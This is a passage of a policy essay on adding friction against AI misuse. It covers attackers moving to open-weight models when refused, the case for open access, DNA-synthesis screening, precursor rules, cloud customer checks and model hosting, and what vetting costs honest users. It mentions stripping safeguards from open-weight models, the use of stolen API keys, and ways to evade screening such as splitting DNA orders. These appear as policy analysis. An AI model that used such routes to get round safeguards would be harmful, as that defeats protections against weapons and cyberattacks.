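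Displacement hurts attackers less if they mix models, using the substitute only for the steps the guarded model refuses. In the ten-step example, an attacker succeeded about 35% of the time with the guarded model (90% a step) and about 11% with the substitute (80% a step). If the guarded model refused three steps and the attacker used the substitute only for those, the attacker would succeed about 24% of the time (0.9⁷ × 0.8³). The refusals would prevent less than a third of the successes, compared with more than two thirds if the attacker moved the whole project to the substitute.

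The company would still have records of the other seven steps, though, and might notice something odd in them or use them to help investigators later. If the attacker moved everything to an open-weight model, the company would have no such records. So when a company refuses only the most dangerous steps, displacement undoes some of the effect of the refusals, but the company keeps some of the benefit of monitoring.

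The evidence from 2025 may also be out of date. Alternatives lagged further behind Claude then, so an attacker who left gave up more. GLM-5.3 has weakened attackers' reason to stay if they stayed because Claude was much better, but it has changed less if they stayed because Claude was convenient or because someone else was paying.

### When whole populations lose access

When a ban cuts off everyone in a country at once, researchers can in principle measure what share of users switch by comparing that country with its neighbours. Individual cases can't show this share.

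Italy provided one such test. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians turned to tools for getting around the block, according to data on Google searches and on the use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is.

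The quick recovery may mean that many people soon regained access, but programmers could also have returned to their old way of working. The size of the drop is also doubtful. In a later paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky used data on more than 36,000 programmers and found that the ban slowed experienced programmers on routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code.

Italians who got around the ban probably went back to ChatGPT, because a location block stops working once the user appears to be somewhere else. Pornhub visitors also used VPNs to get around location blocks. A VPN doesn't help someone whose account lacks approval for a dangerous capability, because the company checks the account, not the location. Italians in 2023 also had no open-weight model as good as ChatGPT to switch to. The ban is therefore better evidence of how quickly people get around a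 crude barrier than of how many would now leave for an open-weight model.

A more recent case looks like a better test. In June 2026, the US government allowed only American citizens to access Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took Fable 5 offline. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day later. Users had a reason to switch just as a new alternative became available.

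That timing also makes the effect hard to measure. Use of GLM-5.2 would have grown after its release even without the order, because it was new, cheap and probably the best open-weight model available. The number of GLM-5.2 users in late June would therefore not show how many had come from Fable 5. A researcher would need to compare customers who had used Fable 5 with similar customers who had not.

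Many customers also had a closer substitute than GLM-5.2. On a benchmark of business documents such as spreadsheets and memos, Fable 5 was rated 1,587, Opus 4.8 1,356 and GLM-5.2 1,266. If these work like ordinary Elo ratings, judges would prefer Fable 5's work to GLM-5.2's about 86% of the time, and Opus 4.8's work to GLM-5.2's about 63% of the time. The restriction did not name Opus 4.8, so people who lost Fable 5 could most easily switch to another Claude model. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reported that American officials later allowed a limited return of the Mythos models, and advised companies that GLM-5.2 was worth evaluating but was not a replacement for Mythos.

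The order was less precise than the checks companies use. It sorted people by citizenship, which barely predicts whether they are dangerous, and honest users abroad had no way to qualify. A company that loses customers after a measure like that can't conclude that an ID check would have driven away as many.

### The argument for opening access

Some security researchers conclude from the short lag that companies should stop restricting their models' hacking abilities. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), Joshua Saxe argues that companies should make these abilities widely available in closed models and rely on monitoring, detecting abuse and responding quickly.

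Saxe argues that defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. Defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check software before they release it. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation by older methods, so AI adds less to what they can do. In Saxe's view, restricting closed models takes little from attackers, who can use an open-weight model a few months behind, remove its refusals and train it further for attacks. Saxe also expects few attackers to rely on closed models, because dedicated teams at the companies that run them will spot and block them.

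Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes what criminals could do with a private model as good as GLM-5.2, such as directing teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in with little effort. Saxe complains that GLM-5.2 removed much of the friction that had held attackers back, while most defenders still lacked access to Mythos.

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, also favours wide access. The best example for that position is the July break-in, in which the attacker followed no usage policy and safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked the victim.

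The labs reply that restricted access gave defenders time. Fasano and colleagues point out that partners in Project Glasswing could search for flaws before attackers had a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They accept that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders, but judge that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the model by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills come close to the best. Both companies would lose business if customers moved to free models, while Hugging Face would benefit.

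Saxe's claim about the lag is well supported, and GLM-5.3 has since strengthened it. The claim that defenders gain more is less certain, because maintainers had repaired only a small share of what Glasswing found. The point about skilled attackers leaves out the less skilled ones, whom friction is most likely to stop. Saxe's own description of hacking agents suggests that private models could help less skilled attackers a great deal.

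The prediction that attackers will avoid closed models fits the evidence worst, since so many have used Claude. If attackers stay, monitoring can catch them, which supports Saxe's advice to keep them on a watched service. The net-harm example also supports this advice, because a check that drove misusers off a well-monitored service could do more harm than good. But opening access would also give those attackers a stronger tool until they were noticed. The ShinyHunters affiliates used their stolen key for about three weeks, long enough to do a lot of damage.

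So the disagreement depends largely on how fast companies catch misuse. Wide access would do little harm if Anthropic could spot an attacker within an hour, but if that typically takes weeks, a check at the start is more useful, at least until an open-weight model offers the same help. Open-weight models lag by four to seven months, so that may not be long. Friction on a particular hacking ability might help most in the first half-year after release, and then mainly inconvenience honest users unless the company moves it to newer abilities.

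Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. Saxe worries that if businesses in democratic countries come to depend on Chinese models, software under the indirect influence of the Chinese government will run commands on their servers. Saxe accepts that American open-weight models would give attackers more capability to use unobserved, but considers dependence on China the greater risk. This advice is hard to reconcile with the proposal to rely on monitoring, since nobody can monitor a model that people run on their own machines. The advice makes sense only if attackers will get similar models from China anyway.

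A commentator in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, expects users to move to unguarded models and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". The commentator argues that governments should improve the security of public and private systems instead of insisting on strong safeguards, to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Saxe similarly urges organisations to fix well-known weaknesses, such as outdated software and logins that need only a password. This work would help whether or not access to dangerous models can be restricted, and no matter who has the best model.

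These arguments apply poorly to biology. Defenders can use a hacking model to find a flaw and then fix it, sometimes within days, but a model that helps design a dangerous virus doesn't give everyone else immunity to it. The lag in biology is also unmeasured and may be longer. A company could accept Saxe's case for opening up its models' hacking abilities and still have good reason to keep strict checks on virology.

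## Where can friction be placed so that it is hard to avoid?

Nobody can add a check to an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded. But the person using it may still need something that other people control, such as DNA, chemicals or rented computers. A check on one of those works whichever model gave the advice, including stronger open-weight models released later.

Displacement depends largely on how close the nearest substitute is and how much effort it takes to reach. Friction should therefore be hardest to avoid at a step that every route to the harm includes and that only a few suppliers control. The number of suppliers matters because a misuser needs to find only one that doesn't check. If each supplier independently has a 95% chance of checking customers properly, the chance that all of them do is 77% with five suppliers (0.95⁵) and 8% with fifty.

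Friction placed on a few suppliers can still be avoided if there is another route. Methamphetamine producers, for example, lost their main source of ingredients in 1995 but recovered.

### Synthetic DNA

A biologist can design a gene on a computer, send the sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the same technology could help someone make a dangerous virus. Private groups responded by developing software that DNA companies could use voluntarily to screen orders, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

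A DNA synthesis company that screens orders uses software to compare each one with a list of "sequences of concern", which is DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The company also checks who the customer is, and looks more closely if the order matches something on the list. Unlike a request for an exploit, a DNA order itself reveals something about the danger. Most biologists never order anything on the list, so the closer check affects few people. The company still has to judge the purpose of those it does affect, such as vaccine researchers, from the same weak evidence that AI companies use.

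In the United States, screening is becoming compulsory for some buyers. In November 2026 the White House replaced a 2024 framework with a stricter policy that takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The same goes for benchtop synthesisers, which are machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. To qualify, a supplier must

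- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with software that the US standards agency NIST has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which gives universities a reason to supervise their staff. NIST will also test suppliers with mock orders, whereas the 2024 framework relied mostly on suppliers' own statements.

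Independent tests are needed because suppliers' voluntary screening did badly in the best-known audit. In a study made public in 2024, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 shipped the fragments.

The software seems to have improved since then. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four screening programs on fragments of dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. Two of them reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and the other two did better after upgrades. But a supplier may not install the best program, or its staff may approve an order despite an alert, so good software doesn't guarantee a good audit result.

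According to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies in the industry to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the industry only just met both targets, and the 90% applied to companies that screen, 72% of all companies would catch a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9). A misuser who picked companies at random would need to try 3.6 on average to find one that missed the order. By comparison, customers had to approach about ten firms to get a shell company without showing identification.

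However, a failed attempt to buy dangerous DNA is riskier than a failed attempt to buy a shell company, because the American policy sends flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI. About seven in ten misusers would therefore trigger a report with their first order. This protection disappears if misusers know which companies don't screen, so Joshua and colleagues also want companies and governments to avoid publishing details that would identify them.

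People can still avoid screening in several ways. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals don't have to use certified suppliers, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, Esvelt also worries that someone could split an order into pieces below the 50-nucleotide limit and spread them across suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back old machines but don't have to. People can also alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, so even perfect screening would not cover every route to a dangerous pathogen.

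Suppliers bear most of the direct cost, and honest researchers will presumably face higher prices and slower orders. Esvelt expects university biosafety officers to have much more work. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get enough money to do its part in time.

Even so, the companies that would pay for screening want the government to require it of everyone. Leaders of American DNA companies signed an open letter in June 2026 asking for a law, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A DNA company that already screens gains from a law that makes its cheaper competitors do the same. The AI companies would benefit too, because strict checks on DNA would make a mistake by one of their models less dangerous, and others would pay for those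 checks. NTI wants Congress to combine the House and Senate bills into one that covers every supplier.

Other governments have acted separately, with Britain issuing voluntary screening guidance in 2024 and the European Commission proposing binding rules in December 2025. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. That would bring in large exporters, but not small suppliers that sell only in their own countries.

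### Ingredients for explosives

Ordinary shops sell chemicals that people can use to make explosives, including some fertilisers and strong hydrogen peroxide, which is also used for bleaching and cleaning. EU Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bars members of the public from buying the riskiest ones above set concentrations. A country may instead issue licences to people with a legitimate reason, and the seller must then check the licence and the buyer's identity. Businesses don't need a licence, but sellers must ask about their trade and how they intend to use the chemical. Sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

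This step is much easier to avoid than DNA synthesis. Thousands of shops sell these chemicals, and someone who can't get one may be able to use another. Buyers can also pose as businesses. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, set up a farming company to buy fertiliser for a bomb. A seller following the present rules would have asked what the fertiliser was for, and Breivik could have said it was for his farm.

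It is hard to tell how much the rules have helped, because attacks with homemade explosives are too rare for a useful comparison of the years before and after. An earlier EU regulation had applied since September 2014, yet the attackers in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016 used explosives made with hydrogen peroxide. At least one case suggests that reporting suspicious purchases can help. In April 2015, staff at a hardware shop near Frankfurt became suspicious of a couple who had bought an unusual amount of hydrogen peroxide, and police found a pipe bomb in their home. Shop staff may notice that a purchase makes no sense even when the buyer's papers are good enough to pass a licence check.

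The burden falls on shop staff, who must recognize odd purchases, and on hobbyists who used these chemicals harmlessly. Most customers never notice the rules because weaker versions of the same products remain on sale.

### Rented computers

Training a leading AI model takes so much computing that most developers rent it from cloud companies. A few large American firms, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, supply much of it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make these companies verify any customer who buys enough computing to train a model at the level of the best then available, such as GPT-4.

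Cloud companies would check customers who buy more than a set number of calculations in total. They charge by the hour for each chip, so they could work out this total without looking at the customer's data. They would identify the customer's real owners, ask in general terms about the project, and watch for use that didn't fit the answer. They would also report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim prefer this to relying on chip export bans alone, because nobody can recall an exported chip, whereas a cloud company can cut off a customer at any moment.

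This would affect few customers, since only a handful of models had reached the threshold in 2023. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so anyone affected could afford the paperwork. Verifying bank customers, which covers nearly everyone, is far more expensive. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion to comply with financial crime rules in 2022.

Banking also shows why enforcement matters. American regulators ignored breaches of the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Reporting then rose sharply, but so did evasion, as some customers split their cash transactions into smaller ones to avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer could similarly divide a project among several cloud companies. Egan and Heim want the companies to share information to catch this, although competition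 law may limit what the companies can share.

The scheme would do much less about people who misuse models that already exist. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), someone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. At $5,000, this would be one ten-thousandth of the estimated cost of training GPT-4, too little to trigger a check at Egan and Heim's threshold. Lowering the threshold far enough would mean checking a huge number of ordinary customers, and the cloud company still couldn't easily tell what they were doing. Egan and Heim accept that some smaller models raise concerns about chemical weapons and hacking, and leave those to other safeguards.

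Cloud checks are therefore mainly a way to monitor who makes powerful models. Even for that purpose, a fixed computing threshold goes out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Further training of an existing model, as with GLM-5.3, may also stay below the threshold. Developers who own their chips, or rent them from a company in a country without the rule, would escape a check that applied only to American cloud companies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for governments to be able to halt large training runs and for additional checks earlier in the supply chain, where companies make and sell the chips.

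The US government took up part of the idea. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement rested on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department finalised the rule. Egan and Heim's broader version, which would also have applied to American customers, never became a proposed rule.

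### Sites that host models

People usually get open-weight models from one of a few major websites. These sites have some control over who finds a harmful model, though not over what happens after it is downloaded. The best evidence comes from sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images or videos of real people, made without their consent.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfake images of particular people, most of them on the site Civitai. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Of the more than 2,000 models it examined closely, 96% targeted women.

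Deepfake video depends on a similarly small number of tools. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) counted search results for ten popular open-weight video models in online communities. Two model families, Wan 2.x and Stable Video Diffusion, accounted for 86% of the results in three Reddit groups devoted to sexual content, compared with 40% in three general groups. The concentration on Civitai is weaker evidence, because Wan made up 94% of the sexual videos there but also 91% of the others, so it may just be the most popular model. The counts also measure search results rather than use, and sexual content rather than abuse.

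Kamachee and colleagues think a developer can do a lot before releasing a model, and their main example is the image model Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained the first version on barely filtered internet images, then removed sexual images from the training data for version 2. The table shows how many modified versions of each model Civitai hosted, with the last column calculated from the other two.

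| Version | Modified for sexual content | Ratio to other modified versions | Other modified versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

Most of the drop from 37,075 to 186 happened because hardly anyone adopted version 2 for anything; versions for other purposes also fell by about 99%. The ratio between the two, which more than halved, is a fairer measure of what filtering did. Users also still had version 1, and one complained on Reddit that people had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't make sexual content. After the backlash, Stability AI appears to have gone back to training on sexual images for the XL version, so a safeguard that only one company applies can drive away enough users that the company abandons it.

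Users can also get around one host's restrictions by moving models to another. In May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models made to imitate real people. Users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, whose rules also banned them. Some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

Civitai's ban is still useful. The more than 5,000 models are a small part of the almost 35,000 that Hawkins and colleagues counted, although the two counts may not cover the same models and other copies may circulate privately. Someone who wants a particular model now has to know where to look. Kamachee and colleagues argue that this matters because many of the people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. They compare it with film and music piracy, where one study found that removing links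 to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. Determined users could still find the copies, but many opportunistic users didn't bother to look for them.

The comparison with piracy is imperfect because a pirate who gives up can buy a legal version, while someone who wants a fake image of a classmate has no legal alternative. The effort of searching may still deter an impulsive teenager, much as gun waiting periods can deter impulsive acts, but it would do little to stop someone who spends weeks planning a cyberattack. For example, if hosts removed copies of GLM-5.3 that lack safeguards, a serious attacker could make another for a few thousand dollars.

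Moderation costs the hosts money and takes staff time, and it also restricts people who use much the same tools to make sexual images of consenting adults. A control point helps only if its owner uses it. Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's xAI, produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour in January 2026, although xAI could have blocked every request.

### Barring Chinese models from federal work

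In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives proposed placing friction on buyers. Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and creating a record of which models each product contains, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). In October the government had ordered 102 civilian agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and remove any they had, although no public record showed that an agency was using them, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

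The House Homeland Security Committee compares these models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress was warned about Huawei in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove its equipment from American networks. A model is harder to find than a radio mast, because someone can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. This is also the main way round the proposed ban, which is why the committees want a record of what products contain.

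A purchasing ban can reduce the government's dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it is a poor safeguard against misuse, because criminals don't need federal contracts and could download GLM-5.3 as easily as before. Honest contractors, meanwhile, would have to replace cheap models that work well. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor told the committees that they used Chinese models, though the ban would affect such companies only in their federal or sensitive work. Building a competitive American open-weight model, as recommended, would make it easier for them to switch, but it would also give people who misuse AI another model that nobody can monitor.

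### Why software attacks offer fewer places to check

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs physical things, including biological material, laboratory equipment and somewhere to work. Each purchase gives a supplier a chance to ask questions or notice something odd. If a project needed four purchases and each supplier independently turned away half of all misusers, only about 6% would get all four (0.5⁴). Real checks aren't independent, since someone with a clean record and a plausible employer might pass every one, but four imperfect checks are still likely to stop more people than one.

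A hacker may need only a laptop, an internet connection and a model. Once the model is on the laptop or a rented machine, no supplier has to approve the next step. The hacker can retry a failed exploit in private, whereas a biologist whose experiment fails may have to order more material. An exploit is also easy to share, so one person who gets past a check can supply many others.

The 2026 attacks on South Korean banks show how little an attacker may depend on companies that could impose friction. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attackers used Claude Code alongside an open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Only Claude Code had to run through a service whose owner could have asked for identification.

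Biology's advantage may not last. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) warns that technical barriers are falling faster than regulators can keep up. A benchtop synthesiser moves one of the checks from a company that handles thousands of orders to the misuser's own laboratory, so the new American policy requires new machines to run only jobs that verified software has approved. A machine in private hands is easier to tamper with than a company's ordering system, so this check may be weaker than a supplier's.

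Software attacks have a few steps that are hard to skip. Extortionists usually have to turn a ransom into money they can spend, often through a cryptocurrency exchange that must verify its customers, although studies of banks and shell companies suggest that such checks are unreliable. These checks also don't stop attackers who only want to cause damage.

Every attacker also has to get into the victim's systems, whichever model they use. A hospital can make that harder by requiring staff to log in with a physical security key and by installing security updates promptly. Attackers can't avoid this friction by switching models, as they could with a check on one company's model. But each hospital has to set it up itself, and its doctors and nurses have to go through the extra step every time they log in.

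## What does friction cost honest users, and when is it fair to impose it?

Logging in with a security key takes a nurse a few seconds each time. American rules that resemble vetted access have burdened scientists who study dangerous pathogens much more, and researchers have tried to measure that burden.

### What tighter rules did to research on dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with training in microbiology and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria from a supplier, using false letterhead that made a private home look like a laboratory. No law barred anyone from buying the bacteria, and the supplier's staff became suspicious only when Harris phoned to complain that the order hadn't arrived. According to *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015), the case led Congress in 1996 to make laboratories register before they sent or received "select agents",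 the microbes and toxins most likely to be used as weapons. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the rules to everyone who possessed select agents and required background checks on anyone with access.

Dias and colleagues (2010) compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules don't cover. The table shows the number of research papers produced per million dollars of funding. The last column is calculated from the other two.

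| | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost per paper also rose for the unregulated bacterium. Adjusted for that increase, the cost per paper rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

The rules probably caused only part of this. Morse points out that Dias and colleagues didn't account for the kind of research, and animal studies in high-security laboratories cost far more than bench work. Funding also jumped after 2001, and papers appear years after the money is granted, so a sudden increase would lower papers per dollar for a while under any rules. These objections are sound, although Morse had some reason to defend the rules, having worked for the agency that helps run the select-agent programme and co-chaired the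 committee that designed the first ones.

Scientists' accounts suggest that the rules slowed them down. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that some researchers said their work took twice as long because of paperwork, and that grant money was going on guards, walls and cameras. In 1998, Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, needed about a month to get clearance for the highest-security laboratory. By 2010, a newcomer needed six to nine months just to enter a laboratory one level below that and start training.

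Other feared effects didn't appear. The number of papers published each year rose after 2002, and CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports no mass exodus of scientists. New researchers entered the field, although many soon left. Collaboration with foreign scientists fell for anthrax but not for Ebola. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the background check as the most effective part of the rules. Many also worried that accidentally breaking a rule would damage their careers, a burden that paper counts don't measure.

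The benefit is harder to measure. Laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released agents between 2004 and 2010, and none involved theft. But nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without the rules.

### Fifty honest people for each misuser

Checks can also cost honest people by refusing them. Suppose 1 applicant in 1,000 for a dangerous AI capability is a misuser, and reviewers wrongly reject 5% of honest applicants. They then refuse about 50 honest people (0.05 × 999) for each misuser among the applicants. If b is the share of applicants who are misusers and f is the share of honest applicants whom reviewers reject, the number is

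f × (1 − b) / b.

If reviewers also caught 90% of misusers, about 98% of the people they refused would still be honest. A refusal is therefore very weak evidence against the person refused, and a company would be wrong to treat it as grounds for suspicion later.

The ratio is a poor measure of whether a scheme is worthwhile, because it gets worse when the scheme deters misusers. If nine misusers in ten decided not to apply, reviewers would refuse about 500 honest people for each misuser who still applied, even though the scheme would keep out more misusers than before. The ratio also doesn't account for how serious the misuse is. Delaying 50 researchers by a few weeks may be reasonable to stop one person from making a dangerous virus, but unreasonable to stop a minor fraud.

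Letting people reapply helps if the mistakes are random. A second try would then cut wrongful refusals from 5% to 0.25%, or from 50 honest people to two or three, though misusers would also get a second try. But many refusals aren't random. For example, a small firm without the right certificates will be refused every time until it gets them.

The 5% figure is invented, and an independent test suggests that identity checks alone can wrongly reject people more often than that. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports the test, which was run with the US General Services Administration. For each of five commercial products, 3,991 people used their own phones to photograph their ID and their face. Four products wrongly rejected between 10.5% and 15.8% of them, and the fifth rejected 53.1%. At 10.5%,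 the example would produce about 105 wrongful refusals for each misuser.

Real users would probably do better, because the participants didn't learn whether a check had succeeded and so couldn't take a better photograph and try again, as Anthropic allows. Fatima and colleagues kept the companies anonymous, so we can't tell from the results how well checks work at Persona, the contractor that Anthropic and OpenAI use.

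One of the five products wrongly rejected Black people and people with darker skin significantly more often than other people. The best product showed no significant difference between groups, so a company can avoid much of this unfairness by testing products before it chooses one.

### How many people give up

No independent figure seems to exist for how many people abandon an AI company's identity check. The closest public evidence comes from the US tax agency, the IRS, which required a strict check for Direct File, its free online tax-filing tool.

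The IRS (2024) reported that 677,663 people finished a questionnaire to see whether they could use Direct File, its free tax-filing tool, during the trial year, and 423,450 then created or signed in to an account. About 38% therefore stopped where the identity check began. But only 12% of taxpayers were eligible for the trial, so many of those who left had presumably learned that they couldn't use the tool. The 38% is therefore an upper limit on the share deterred by the identity check, and the real share could be far lower.

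An internal IRS report the next year listed the identity check as one possible reason people dropped out, according to Route Fifty's *Direct File is 'beloved by its users,' internal IRS report says* (2025). In *Direct File and identity verification*, Zucker and Given (2026) quote the Direct File team's blunter statement that "identity verification deterred taxpayers". Neither account gives a number for this effect.

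Vendors' published success rates can leave out people who quit. According to GAO's *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025), a report by the US government's auditor, the IRS's contractor ID.me calculates a "true pass rate" that excludes people who abandon the process and people it considers probable fraudsters. If 100 honest people start, 60 pass, 20 fail and 20 give up, this rate would be 75% (60/80), although only 60% got in. The head of the IRS told Congress in 2022 that about 70% of users got through ID.me's check, compared with about 40% under the previous system. The remaining 30% or so were some mixture of fraudsters, people who failed and people who gave up.

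Even a full count of abandoned checks would miss some people. Biometric Update's *Challenges remain in effective digital ID management for public benefits, report says* describes 21 American benefits applications that required an identity check before people could begin. Agencies' figures for abandoned applications might not include those who couldn't pass the check, because they never started an application. Similarly, an AI company can count people who stop halfway through an application, but not researchers who read the requirements and close the page.

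### Who is left out

Some honest people can't qualify however patiently they apply. Anthropic and OpenAI generally offer the highest levels of access for security work only to organisations. An independent researcher with a long public record of finding flaws therefore gets less access than a new employee with no record at an approved firm. The companies have a reason for this, since an employer can supervise its staff, but they are judging people partly by their employer instead of their trustworthiness.

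Location can rule people out as well. A virologist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has no legitimate way to apply, whatever their credentials. Many people who buy Claude accounts from resellers live in such countries, and most of them seem harmless. But misusers can hide among them, so refusing a whole country can make its few dangerous users harder to detect.

Requiring identity documents excludes others. Anthropic requires a physical government ID and may require a phone with a camera, which rules out someone whose passport has expired or who has only a digital ID. GAO reports that the IRS lets taxpayers phone or visit an office instead, and that since 2022 they have been able to prove their identity in a video call with an employee rather than submit a selfie. An AI company could offer similar calls, though each would take an employee's time.

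Security requirements burden small teams most. Red Team Access comes with conditions such as background checks and network restrictions, and only customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan or its API can apply. If meeting these conditions took 80 hours of work regardless of team size, a firm with four testers would spend 20 hours per tester, while a team of 75 would spend about one. The large team probably had most of the controls already. Anthropic has good reason to set these conditions, because a thief could steal a powerful tool from a careless firm, but they also give large firms an advantage over small competitors.

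People who haven't applied for verification may find out about the rules at a bad moment. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a request to Claude Code for help analysing malware that searched for login details, including in Claude Code's own files. Claude Code refused and linked to the verification programme. This is one person's account from memory, but Graham Helton and Hugging Face had similar experiences.

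### What happens to the documents

Anyone who passes an ID check leaves sensitive data behind. According to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026), Anthropic says it designed its check to collect the minimum information necessary. The verification company Persona holds the ID and selfie images, so someone who breaks into Anthropic doesn't automatically get them. But Persona checks people for many customers, which makes its collection attractive to thieves.

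Kolas (2026), in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, describes how hackers broke into a contractor for the chat service Discord and exposed about 70,000 government IDs. Users had submitted the IDs to appeal after an automated system wrongly judged that they might be underage. These honest users were harmed first by the system's mistake and then by the process for correcting it.

In 2026 a service on the dark web offered 153 million scans of American and Canadian driving licences. Reporters traced them to IDScan.net, which mainly checks customers' ages in shops and other physical places. The company acknowledged that an intruder may have copied customer data from its cloud storage. Kolas wrote an opinion piece against age-check laws, so the examples are selective, but both involve documents that people handed over for an identity or age check. Victims can't replace their faces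 the way they can replace a stolen password or even a passport number.

The size of a leak depends heavily on how long the vendor keeps the documents. If 1,000 people a year apply for vetted access and the vendor keeps their documents for three years, a thief could eventually steal the documents of 3,000 people at once. If the vendor deletes each document after two days, a thief would find those of about five people. GAO reports that the IRS requires ID.me to delete biometric data, such as selfies, within 24 to 48 hours. The IRS also demands proof of deletion and has inspected the code that does the deleting.

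Deleting identity data can make fraud harder to prevent. ID.me told GAO that the IRS's privacy rules had weakened its defences against fraud. An AI company that deletes everything might also fail to recognise banned misusers who return, and recognising them is one of the main benefits of checking identity. The company could delete the images but keep a coded version of the document number. It could then still recognise someone who reused the same passport, and the code would be much less useful to a thief.

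Approved users also give up privacy, because Anthropic generally retains their conversations. A penetration tester's conversations could include details of a client's unfixed security flaws. Anthropic exempts some organisations and plans to let others store the data in cloud systems they control, but an independent researcher is unlikely to have either option.

### Private companies as gatekeepers

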